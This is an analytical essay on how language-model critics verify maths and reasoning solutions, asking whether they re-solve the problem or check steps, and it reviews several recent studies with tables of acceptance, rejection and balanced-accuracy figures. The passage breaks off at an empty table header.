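*Variation in Verification* sorted 4,444 problems into four equal groups by difficulty. About half were maths problems, and the rest were multiple-choice questions testing knowledge or reasoning about a text. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of these solutions that were correct, averaged over all the models.

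Every model then judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. The main results cover critics that didn't reason at length, because the researchers turned off the long chain of thought in the three Qwen3 models. They reported how often critics accepted correct solutions separately from how often they rejected wrong ones, so a lenient critic doesn't look more accurate just because most solutions in a group are correct.

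The critics accepted more correct solutions as problems got easier, in all three domains and for every family of models. Their rejection of wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. These results barely changed when Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to check each step on the maths problems.

The drop in acceptance on harder problems fits both idealised critics. Rejection distinguishes them better, since a step checker should miss more errors as problems get harder, while a re-solver would reject nearly all wrong free-text answers at any difficulty. Rejection shows no trend with difficulty, which favours re-solving.

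But the critics rejected far too few wrong solutions to be re-solvers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To reject so few, a re-solver would have to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B 83% of the time. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of only 60% on questions with four options, where chance agreement is far more likely. Some of the solutions may have been correct but marked wrong by mistake, which would account for a larger share of a strong generator's apparent errors, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

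The researchers' explanation is that weak generators make mistakes that are visible in the text of the solution. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers, and found that these errors became rarer as the generators got stronger. If critics catch these errors and miss the rest, they are doing a shallow form of step checking, in which they read the solution and notice that something looks wrong.

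### What goes wrong when critics reject correct solutions

To learn why critics reject correct solutions, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check whether GPT-4o's critiques included a solution or claim of the critic's own and, if so, whether it contained a mistake. Among hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake, and the share grew with difficulty. The researchers conclude that critics often reject correct solutions because their own reference answer is wrong.

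This probably overstates how often that happens, because the labelling instructions counted even a partial or implicit solution, including any statement about what is true in the problem. A critic that checked one step and wrote "this length should be 12, not 9" would count as having produced its own solution. If it was wrong about the length, the critique would count as containing a solving mistake, even though the critic never tried to solve the problem. About 60% of the wrongful rejections didn't meet even this loose definition. But GPT-4o could have worked out a wrong answer without writing it down, and the labels wouldn't capture that.

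One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a critic has re-solved the problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The generator got this right. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six balls would work, but then said the probability should be 1/5 because Bob has to return "one specific ball out of the 6", which would give 1/6. GPT-4o compared the solution with its own answer, but its written reasoning doesn't derive that answer.

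The results on the hardest language-reasoning questions are better evidence of re-solving. On those questions, the critics' balanced accuracy was below the 0.5 that guessing would give. The idealised re-solver also falls below chance on multiple-choice questions it can't solve, with a balanced accuracy of 0.25 when there are three options.

The researchers give this explanation and point out that the effect should shrink as the number of possible answers grows. The same critic would score 0.44 with ten options and 0.5 with free-text answers. They saw no scores below chance on the knowledge questions, which have ten options, or on maths.

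But the cause could also be something odd about the questions. One of them states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", since nothing in the text rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B, the critic, rejected a correct solution because it thought the answer was clearly "no". It was using its own answer, but that answer came from ordinary knowledge, and many readers would agree with it.

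### How much solving ability helps at each level of difficulty

Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more also judged better, and in maths the relationship was almost linear. Among problems of similar difficulty, it was linear throughout only at medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems that models solved 40% to 50% of the time. On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better critics. On easy ones, judging improved linearly up to a solving rate of about 90%, then steeply.

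The paper gives approximate figures for a few critics on maths problems, which we can compare with what re-solving alone would achieve. A free-text re-solver that solves a share *c* of problems has a balanced accuracy and an AUC of (1 + *c*)/2.

| Maths problems that models solve | Critic | Share it solves | Predicted by re-solving | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% of the time | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
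| 20–30% of the time | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% of the time | an unnamed critic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% of the time | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If critics re-solved the problem, each 10-point gain in solving ability would raise balanced accuracy by 5 points. On the harder problems in the table, Qwen3-32B's extra 20 points of solving ability brought no gain in balanced accuracy, and on the easier ones an extra 30 points brought a gain of 5. These are rough readings for a few models, but they suggest that critics without long reasoning leave much of their solving ability unused when they judge.

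Critics also fail to make full use of their solving ability on the easiest problems, which models solve at least 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, so re-solving would have given both critics a nearly perfect score, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. The researchers attribute the difference to the subtle errors of strong generators, which a critic may overlook even if it can solve the problem. A critic that compared final answers with its own wouldn't have to notice such errors.

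### Qwen3 with thinking turned on

All these results are for critics that answer without a long chain of thought. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, as reasoning-trained critics that reason at length before answering but still give only a verdict.

As before, the critics accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and rejected fewer wrong ones from stronger generators. The only difference was that, with thinking, they also rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems in all three domains, a trend that critics without thinking had not shown.

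A step checker would behave this way because errors are easier to notice on easy problems, and so would a re-solver that makes some of the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a re-solver repeats the generator's wrong answer in 60% of the cases where it gets a problem wrong. If it solves 90% of easy problems, it rejects 94% of the wrong solutions to them. If it solves 30% of hard problems, it rejects only 58% of the wrong solutions to those. Long reasoning made the verdicts depend more on difficulty, as one would expect if the critics had started either re-solving each problem or checking its solution.

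### Dividing a gain into two parts

Splitting verdicts by whether the critic solved the problem also suggests a way to estimate how much of a reasoning critic's advantage comes from solving more problems. The following numbers are invented.

| Critic | Problems solved | Verdicts right on solved problems | Verdicts right on failed problems | Verdicts right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
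| Reasoning-trained | 80% | 90% | 65% | 85% |

The gain is 12.5 points. If the ordinary critic solved 80% of the problems but kept the same accuracy within each group, it would be right on 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80% of solutions, 7.5 points more than it actually is. On this calculation, solving more problems accounts for 60% of the gain, and the other 5 points come from better verdicts within each group.

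The answer can depend on the order of the steps. If the reasoning critic were right 95% of the time on problems it solved and 60% on those it failed, solving another 30% of the problems would add 7.5 points at the ordinary critic's accuracies but 10.5 at the reasoning critic's. With the numbers in the table, the order doesn't matter because the gap in accuracy between solved and failed problems is 25 points for both critics.

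A more serious difficulty is that the calculation isn't causal. It assumes that a newly solved problem becomes as easy for the critic to judge as the problems it could already solve, and that solving it causes the improvement. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because the newly solved problems are harder than the old ones, and the ordinary critic may already have judged them better than the problems neither critic can solve. The next table gives the same two critics' accuracy on three groups of problems, with the same averages on solved and failed problems as before.

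| Problems | Share of all problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both critics solve | 50% | 85% | 93% | 4.0 points |
| Only the reasoning critic solves | 30% | 70% | 85% | 4.5 points |
| Neither critic solves | 20% | 45% | 65% | 4.0 points |

Here only 4.5 of the 12.5 points come from problems that some critics can solve and others can't, less than the 7.5 points that the calculation gave for solving. Even the 4.5 points might not come from solving, because training that made a critic better at following arguments would also help it on these problems. Accuracy on the other two groups of problems rose by about as much, though the critics' ability to solve them didn't change.

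The error can also go the other way. A critic may solve a problem 60% of the time before reasoning training and 95% after it. With a single attempt at each stage, the problem may well count as solved both times, and any benefit from solving it more reliably would then appear in the table as better judging.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the critic solved the problem while judging it. To assess error localisation, one would have to repeat the calculation on flawed solutions alone and count how often the critic identified the step containing the error.

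Even the simple version of this calculation needs data that papers on critics rarely report. It requires one model's success at solving each problem with long reasoning on and off, and its verdicts on the same solutions in both modes. *Variation in Verification* comes close, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B judged solutions in both modes. But the paper plots their acceptance and rejection rates by difficulty and by generator, not by whether the critic solved the problem, so readers can't do the calculation from the published results. The researchers already have 64 solutions per problem from each of the two models with thinking off, and would need the same number with thinking on.

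## Experiments that give the critic a solution or make it write one

Sorting a critic's verdicts by whether it solved the problem can't show that solving made the verdicts better. To get closer to the cause, researchers have given critics a correct or wrong solution, made them write their own solution first, and told them not to solve the problem. Most of these experiments score verdicts, and each changes something besides the critic's access to a solution.

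### What a reference should change

Showing a critic the right answer can help test whether it judges by re-solving the problem. If it does, the right answer should add little on problems the critic solves, because it already had the answer. On problems it fails, its verdicts should improve a lot, because the right answer replaces its wrong one. A critic that shows this pattern was probably relying on its own solution.

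This inference is weaker than it looks. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from the idealised re-solver and a step checker on free-text problems where half of the solutions are correct. The step checker's figures are invented.

| Critic | Solved problems, no reference | Solved problems, with reference | Failed problems, no reference | Failed problems, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
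| Re-solver | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Step checker | 85 | 95 | 65 | 90 |

Both critics gain more on the problems they fail, so a larger gain there isn't enough to identify the re-solver. The step checker gains more on these problems because errors in harder solutions are harder to see, which leaves it more room to improve. Only the re-solver gains nothing on the problems it solves and starts at chance on the ones it fails.

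If a reference greatly improves a critic's verdicts on problems it can solve, we can more safely infer the reverse, that the critic wasn't making good use of its own solution. The ordinary critics that Lin and colleagues tested had plenty of room for such a gain, since some accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers to questions they had solved.

How well a critic locates errors also depends on whether the reference is only a final answer or a worked solution, which the critic can compare with the generator's steps.

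### An answer key for JudgeBench

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave reference answers to 14 decision models. These critics return probabilities for the possible answers to a question but write no text, so they can't write out a solution. One of the tests was JudgeBench, where the critic picks the right answer from a pair. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each question, and Subramanian asked the critic whether each candidate's final answer agreed with it.

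The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the decision models and for critics that write text. Only the decision models received references.

| Critic | Reasons at length? | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | no | 84.6 | 93.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | no | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | no | 70.0 | 91.4 |
| Kev-4B | no | 66.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | no | 65.6 | – |
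| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | yes | 84.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | no | 84.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | yes | 93.1 | – |

The weaker critics gained about 21 points and the stronger ones about 9. But this compares different models, rather than problems one critic can solve with problems it can't. All the critics were also approaching the same ceiling, because GPT-5.6 had in effect solved the problems for them. A critic that picked whichever answer matched the reference, and guessed when the reference didn't help, would need the reference to be right on about 87% of the questions to score 93.4.

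On this test, having a reference answer helped about as much as long reasoning. GPT-5.6 gained 8.7 points when it was allowed to reason, and d1-ultra, which started from nearly the same score, gained 8.8 from the reference. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6 to 84.0, and the reference raised Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, from 66.6 to 88.0.

This result would be expected if reasoning helps critics mainly by giving them an answer, but it shows only that an answer is enough to produce a gain of that size. A critic that used its reasoning to check steps could have gained as much without an answer. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to give the reference to GPT-5.6 with reasoning on and off, and see whether reasoning still helped.

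Subramanian found similar results on a harder selection task, in which the critic chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt. On prompts with a single right answer, GPT-5.6 chose a correct response 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it. The decision models with references scored between 87.2% and 92.8%. One reference served for all 16 responses, so judging many solutions to the same problem this way takes little compute.

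Adding the reference also changed the question, from which of two answers was better to just whether two final answers agreed. Subramanian's checklist condition partly controls for this, because the critic assessed each answer separately, using questions about correctness and completeness but no reference. On JudgeBench, the checklist raised Kev-4B's score by less than two points and lowered Jev's by three, so changing the question alone doesn't explain the gains.

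On RewardBench 2, where the critic picks the best of four responses, references lowered the scores of the strongest decision models. DReX-Max fell from 87.0 to 81.8 and d1-ultra from 86.7 to 79.1, though Kev-4B rose from 57.3 to 68.5. The strongest models' scores probably fell because a reference is useful mostly when there is one right answer, and agreement with a short final answer is a poor measure of quality for many of the benchmark's prompts.

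### Questions that no critic could work out

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested critics on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Typical questions were about the median efficiency of a group of cells or the number of papers that met a condition. Han and colleagues computed the exact answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered each question under six set-ups, most of which let it search the literature, and about 20% of its answers were right.

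The critics were Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models, all from families trained to reason, and they gave only verdicts. They saw each answer with the computed key, with the passages the answering system had retrieved, or with only the question. The table gives Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the truth.

| Critic | Answer key | Retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
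| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With the answer key, Opus was nearly perfect. Without it, Opus rejected 31% of the right answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages barely helped, and Han and colleagues explain that eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. On questions that compared two materials or asked about a trend over the years, Opus was no better than chance without the key, with a kappa of at most 0.09, compared with at least 0.90 with the key.

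These results are sometimes a poor guide to reasoning critics on mathematics. A skilled enough critic can solve an Olympiad problem from its statement, but it can't work out the median of records it can't see. The answers were also only a few sentences long, with no derivation to check. Critics therefore had little chance to re-solve the problem or check steps, so the fall in kappa shows how much they need an answer key when they can do neither. It doesn't show which method they prefer when both are possible.

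One of the six set-ups does give some evidence about checking. It let Qwen3-14B query the database, so the answers came from a small program that a critic could inspect. Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and the answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. It noticed mistakes that it could spot without knowing the right number, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, or a loose filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with tin–lead alloys.

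Seeing the queries also made Opus stricter in general. The published rates imply that it accepted about 84% of this system's right answers without the queries and 76% with them. As a result, its balanced accuracy rose only from about 0.69 to 0.75, while the answer key made it almost perfect. Checking the visible steps helped here, but much less than having the answer.

The key included a rule for how close an answer had to be, such as within 5% for medians. Without the rule, a critic might reject an answer that the rule would accept, even if it knew the exact value. A critic can also use a key badly, as the two Qwen3 models did. Given the key, Qwen3-14B still rejected 17% of the right answers and accepted 10% of the wrong ones.

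### Finding errors without the answer

A reference is less obviously useful for locating an error, because the critic still has to work out from it where the solution went wrong. Two recent studies of how to train small models are relevant because both needed a critic that could do this.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is about distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary model. The researchers took 85 of the student's wrong solutions to problems the teacher usually solved, cut them off at several points, and had the teacher continue from there.

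The teacher solved these problems 82% of the time from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of the student's solution. From that point, 35% of its attempts ended in the student's wrong answer. So the teacher tended to follow the student's mistakes even on problems it could solve.

The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in these unfinished solutions without giving it the right answer. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which did have the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the reported errors to be real. The share was about the same where the teacher could rarely finish the solution correctly (73%) as where it nearly always could (74%). The teacher could therefore recognise errors that it would have followed if it had continued the solution.

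This fits step checking, but the evidence has three weaknesses. The teacher could solve most of these problems from scratch, so it may have compared each solution with its own answer. The researchers also counted an error as real if it followed from an earlier one or repeated it. Many paragraphs late in a wrong solution meet that standard, so even a careless critic would often be right. Finally, the figure covers only the errors the teacher reported, so it doesn't show how many the teacher missed or whether it found the earliest one.

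For training, the researchers did give the teacher the reference answer so that it could criticise solutions to problems it couldn't solve. The student then saw both the critique and the answer while rewriting its solution. Leaving out the answer lowered the trained student's average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 0.85 points, while leaving out the critique lowered it by 5.9 points. With the answer alone, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation. The researchers think it had learned to state the given answer without correcting the derivation.

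### A reference that doesn't show where the error is

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, directly tested whether a model that has a reference solution reacts to the wrong step. In the training method they studied, a model reads its own wrong solution twice, once with a reference solution in its input and once without, and calculates how likely each word is. If the reference helps the model detect the error, its predictions should change most at the wrong step.

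The solutions were for logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and for two sets of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 Think models, which are reasoning-trained, each read their own solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues compared how much the model's predictions changed at the first error in each solution with how much they changed at the correct sentences before it. They measured the difference in standard deviations, so zero means that the predictions changed no more at the error than at a correct sentence. They also subtracted the change produced by a reference for a different problem, to remove the effect of merely having a solution in the input.

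With the right reference, the average difference was between −0.17 and 0.21 across the three models and three sets of problems. The reference also did not help the models tell correct solutions from wrong ones to the same problem. Pooling solutions to different problems sometimes made the results look better, but so did control inputs with no useful content.

Maniparambil and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the same reference and had it write a critique that quoted each wrong sentence and explained the mistake. With this critique in their input, the models reacted clearly to the error, with differences between 0.63 and 1.20. On the logic puzzles, when Qwen3-1.7B had only a reference, its most likely next word was a self-correcting one such as "Wait" 4.9% of the time, both after an error and after a correct sentence. With a critique, this rose to 23.9% after an error and 7.7% after a correct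 sentence.

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error is a search, in which the critic compares the reference with the solution until it reaches the place where they disagree. A model that only scores words as it reads them doesn't do this. A critic that has solved the problem can search the same way, using its own solution as the reference.

So some of the localisation gain from reasoning training could come from comparing two derivations and not from the critic's solution itself. A critic with a long chain of thought can go through both side by side, but an ordinary critic that has the same solution and writes only a short reply may not.

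The result is stronger evidence about the reference than about the critique. The reference didn't make the models react to errors, whereas a critique that quotes the sentence containing the error shows them where to look, so their reaction there is unsurprising. It matters more whether a model can write such a critique from the reference. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a labelled error in 57% to 67% of the solutions. Qwen3-8B did so in 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own solutions, in 18% to 21%.

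These figures are generous because the critics could quote several sentences and the instructions favoured reporting too many errors over too few, so the small models may not have been much better than chance. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage, because an error counted as real only if both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it. The tested models' own critiques had a smaller effect than GPT-5.2's. The largest tested model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, reacted to errors with differences between 0.40 and 0.54 when it had its own critique, and between 0.09 and 0.21 with the reference alone. This is probably the best evidence that writing out the comparison helped, since the same model had the same information both times.

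### Direct and contrastive critics

The group that built RealCritic had already used reference solutions to get better critiques from an ordinary model. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to prompt Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A direct critic sees the problem and the candidate solution. A contrastive critic also sees a correct solution by another model and must explain its main ideas before going through the candidate's steps and stopping at the first error.

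The direct critic often approved wrong steps, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. They think it didn't understand the mathematics well enough and that a correct solution supplies the missing understanding. The reference would then be useful for more than comparing answers, because different correct solutions to a problem tend to use the same concepts even when their steps differ.

Even with a reference, the contrastive critic didn't always find the error. Some critiques approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference. A critic that only re-solved the problem and compared answers would do the same when it had to name a wrong step.

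To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues had the critic also write a corrected solution, and kept the critique only if the same model judged the correction right. About half of 665,000 critiques passed, with 92% passing for GSM8K problems and 27% for Olympiad problems, so the model had trouble using a correct solution when the problem was hard. These figures may be slightly off because the model was checking its own corrections.

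Tang and colleagues then trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques without showing it the references. They tested it on ProcessBench with a stricter score than usual, which also required a correct repair of the solution. Averaged over the four sets, the score rose from 41.3 to 50.1. Learning from critiques grounded in references thus closed over a third of the ordinary model's gap to o1-mini, a reasoning-trained model that scored 65.2. Training on direct critiques, or on critiques of solutions with planted errors, was less effective.

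The critic may have improved by solving better or by checking better. One result suggests that it wasn't mainly solving better. When the critic judged and corrected other models' wrong solutions, the share that ended in a right answer rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. For its own earlier solutions, the share rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. A much better solver should have been able to repair more of its own failures. But models are bad at detecting their own mistakes, so a better solver might still have left them uncorrected.

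The contrastive prompt differs from the direct one both in its reference and in its instruction to analyse the problem's ideas first, which by itself might make a critic more careful. A useful control would have been to keep the same instructions but give the critic a correct solution to a different problem.

### Giving the critic a wrong solution

If a critic has worked out its own answer, it should detect when a supplied reference is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them, with the majority mark taken as correct. Most questions were worth one or two marks.

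The critics were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all strong recent models from families trained to reason. They marked each answer three ways: without seeing a solution, with the official solution, and with a deliberately false one. They awarded marks but didn't have to name a wrong step.

Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to the human ones. False solutions made the marks less accurate, and Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the solution they are given. School physics is easy for these models, so they probably could have solved most of the questions and recognized that the false solutions were wrong, but they still relied on them when marking.

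But with the false solutions, the models still tended to give higher marks to the answers that people marked highly. A critic that only compared answers with the false solution would give low marks to nearly all of them, right or wrong, and this pattern would disappear. The models must have kept using something else, such as their own knowledge of the physics or the reasoning in the answer.

Some of that order could have survived only because answers to different questions were ranked together. Each question had only one answer, so a critic that was good at predicting which questions GPT-3.5 would get wrong could rank the answers fairly well without judging any of them.

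The drop in accuracy shows that critics defer to a given solution. People usually present a reference as authoritative, so a critic that trusts it over its own answer may be doing what it was asked. Neither this experiment nor the one in which Krumdick and colleagues edited the expert's answer shows how critics reach a verdict without a reference, or whether they compare the answer with one of their own.

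### Critics that follow what is written in front of them

Critics can defer to a reference even when it isn't labeled as one. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that check the values in an AI agent's commands to other software, such as the vehicle ID in a request for a rental car. The critics scored each value, and the ones that are language models did so with thinking turned off.

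In one test, Ma and colleagues used a search result that listed eight possible values, one of them correct. They changed only the order of the list, so that the correct value was either visible to the critic or past the point where the text was cut off. The critics' AUC was between 0.92 and nearly 1 when they could see the correct value. It fell to between 0.40 and 0.49 when that value was cut off, because the critics then preferred a wrong value that they could see.

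Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the whole history without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. When the critics were given this reference, their AUC rose to at least 0.98. The separate model had information that the critics lacked, so the result resembles the one for solar cells.

Another of their tests is more relevant to re-solving, because the critics had all the information they needed. Some correct values were defaults specified in the software documentation the critics were given, but the critics still often rejected them. Repeating the documented default and listing any related words in the user's request changed the acceptance rate by at most about six percentage points. A reference that explained why the default applied raised it to between 73% and 88%. The critics evidently didn't do this short piece of reasoning themselves,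 although they could use it when it was written out for them. Ma and colleagues selected these cases because the reference said that the default applied, so the size of the gain may not hold more widely.

Three of the four critics also accepted many wrong values when excerpts from the history happened to contain them, between 28 and 49 out of 59. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest language model among the four, accepted only two. Ordinary critics may therefore gain from references partly because they accept whatever matches the text they are given, rather than because they were looking for an answer of their own to compare.

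### Making the critic write its own solution

Of these manipulations, giving a critic its own solution is the closest to natural re-solving. In their second experiment, Lin and colleagues had 11 ordinary critics answer each question, then gave each critic its own answer as the reference when it judged other models' answers. The critics gave only verdicts.

When the critics had their own answers in front of them, the partial correlation on MMLU-Pro between solving a question and judging its answer correctly rose from below 0.3 to between 0.41 and 0.59. A critic that only compared answers would have scored 0.71 in the last section's balanced example, so the critics moved much closer to pure re-solving. Across the three main datasets, 22 of the 33 correlations rose above 0.5.

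This again suggests that ordinary critics re-solve less than instructed. If they had already been solving each question, giving them their own answers shouldn't have changed their verdicts much.

However, part of the rise comes from how the correlation was measured. In the first experiment, a critic could solve a question on one attempt but fail it on another while judging. In the second, the critic's reference answer was also used to decide whether it had solved the question, so this mismatch couldn't occur. The highest correlations, up to 0.93, were on a dialogue task where the critic chose the better of two replies. With only two possible answers, a critic that copies its earlier choice judges correctly exactly when that choice was right, which gives a correlation of 1.

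Verdicts on MMLU-Pro also became more accurate, but only for critics that answered more than about 50% of the questions correctly. The others did better with the original prompt. This seems to show that weak critics had some way of judging answers, such as checking steps, that worked better than comparing them with their own.

But the F1 score that Lin and colleagues use could create this threshold by itself. Suppose a share *p* of the answers are correct. A critic that accepts everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A critic that solves a share *c* of the questions, independently of the generator, and accepts only matching answers has an F1 of about 2*c*/(1 + *c*) if wrong answers rarely match. The second critic scores higher only when *c* is greater than *p*. If about half of the answers were correct, we would expect a threshold near 50% for critics that had been accepting nearly everything.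 Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold probably varies between datasets.

The new prompt also labeled the critic's own answer a "reference answer", which may have made the critic trust it more than an answer it knew was its own. It still told the critic to solve the question again, so the critic could end up with two conflicting solutions of its own.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers to grade-school problems when it was only told to recompute, but 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. On coding problems, the same rule made verdicts less reliable for a 1.7-billion-parameter critic whose own programs were mostly wrong.

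### Telling the critic not to solve the problem

The opposite experiment is to forbid the critic from re-solving the problem and measure how much accuracy it loses. Phan and colleagues forbade re-solving when they ran reasoning-trained models on BIG-Bench Mistake. They added two sentences before the original instructions, the first asking the critic whether any reasoning step was incorrect and the second telling it "Do NOT solve the problem." For ProcessBench, they kept the original prompt, which has no such line.

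Phan and colleagues added the line to keep critics on the task, not to measure the effect of re-solving. With this instruction, Qwen3-4B still located the error in 52% of the flawed solutions, though it may have solved some of the problems anyway.

In one of their printed examples, the solution split a long arithmetic expression into four brackets. It reduced the first, 7 + 2 − 4 × (−5), to 7 + 2 + 20 but gave the total as 30 instead of 29. R1-32B, which had been told not to solve the problem, worked through all four brackets and then went back to the first. Both times it wrote that the total was 30 and missed the error.

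The critic obeyed the instruction not to solve the problem in a sense, since it was checking steps and had no separate plan for a solution. But it also recalculated nearly everything a solver would. The instruction hardly restricts a critic when the steps are simple calculations. It would restrict the critic more on an Olympiad problem, where the hard part is finding a method.

The example also shows how a critic can recalculate a step and still repeat the mistake in it. The calculation wasn't independent, because the critic could see the generator's total of 30. Zhou's critic, which mostly accepted wrong answers despite being told to recompute them, may have failed in the same way. Telling a critic to solve or not to solve the problem is therefore a weak test of re-solving unless researchers also check what the critic did.

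To estimate the effect of telling critics not to solve the problem, researchers would have to give the same critics the same solutions with and without that instruction, and count the traces that contain a full solution under each prompt. If the instruction greatly reduced re-solving but barely changed the localisation scores, the critics' own solutions can't have mattered much. If the scores fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because the instruction might also have made the critics reason less and therefore check fewer steps.

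Khalifa and colleagues changed QwQ-32B-Preview's verdict scores by 10 points or more just by asking it to report different things about the steps. A drop of a few points under one "do not solve" prompt could therefore easily come from the wording, so researchers would have to try several versions, including one of equal length that doesn't mention solving.

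## Flawed solutions whose final answer is right

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets the right answer, 1/4, but only by luck, since the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the pupil's will accept this solution, while one that checks the step will reject it if it knows that you can cancel common factors but not digits.

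Solutions like this help distinguish the two routes without any control over what the critic does. If a critic finds the faulty step in a solution whose final answer is right, a mismatch between final answers can't have alerted it, unless its own answer was wrong.

### How often right answers hide wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues put equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers into ProcessBench. Their annotators found wrong steps in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, which the table breaks down by source. The third column gives the largest share of all errors that a critic could locate if it looked for one only when the final answer was wrong. The last column gives the share that o1-mini, the best reasoning-trained critic tested, located.

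| Source | Right answers with a wrong step | Most errors found by comparing answers | Errors o1-mini located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 65.9% | 74.8% |

Zheng and colleagues don't split critics' accuracy by whether the final answer was right, but their totals give a lower bound. Omni-MATH has 759 flawed solutions, of which 500 end in a wrong answer. o1-mini located about 568 errors, so at least 68 were in solutions with right answers. The true number is probably much higher, since o1-mini is very unlikely to have located every error in the other 500. By the same argument, it located at least 30 errors in right-answer solutions on OlympiadBench.

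A critic that reached a wrong answer of its own would also look for errors in these solutions. But o1-mini accepted 91.7% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, so it can't have done this often, at least on those problems. At least some of its success at locating errors therefore came from something other than comparing final answers. Ordinary critics such as GPT-4o, which located 45.2% of the Omni-MATH errors, are below the limit, so we can't tell from their totals how they worked.

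The solutions in ProcessBench come from ordinary models, but reasoning-trained models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. Of the 117 solutions with right answers, only about half had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad did.

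Newer models reach right answers through faulty reasoning less often, but they still do it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested several models on 32 questions chosen because a weaker model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. Faulty reasoning produced 12 of o4-mini's 25 right answers and 4 of GPT-5's 29.

### Critics that already know the answer

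Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested many reasoning-trained critics on flawed solutions whose final answer is right. They collected 2,530 solutions to university-level science and mathematics problems, and 18 experts judged both the final answer and the derivation. The critics saw the reference answer, usually without a worked solution, and had to say whether the final answer was right and whether the derivation was sound, but they didn't have to locate an error.

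The table gives the accuracy of some critics with and without long reasoning. Under "Whole solution", a solution counts as valid only if the derivation and the answer are both right.

| Critic | Final answer, ordinary | Final answer, reasoning | Whole solution, ordinary | Whole solution, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
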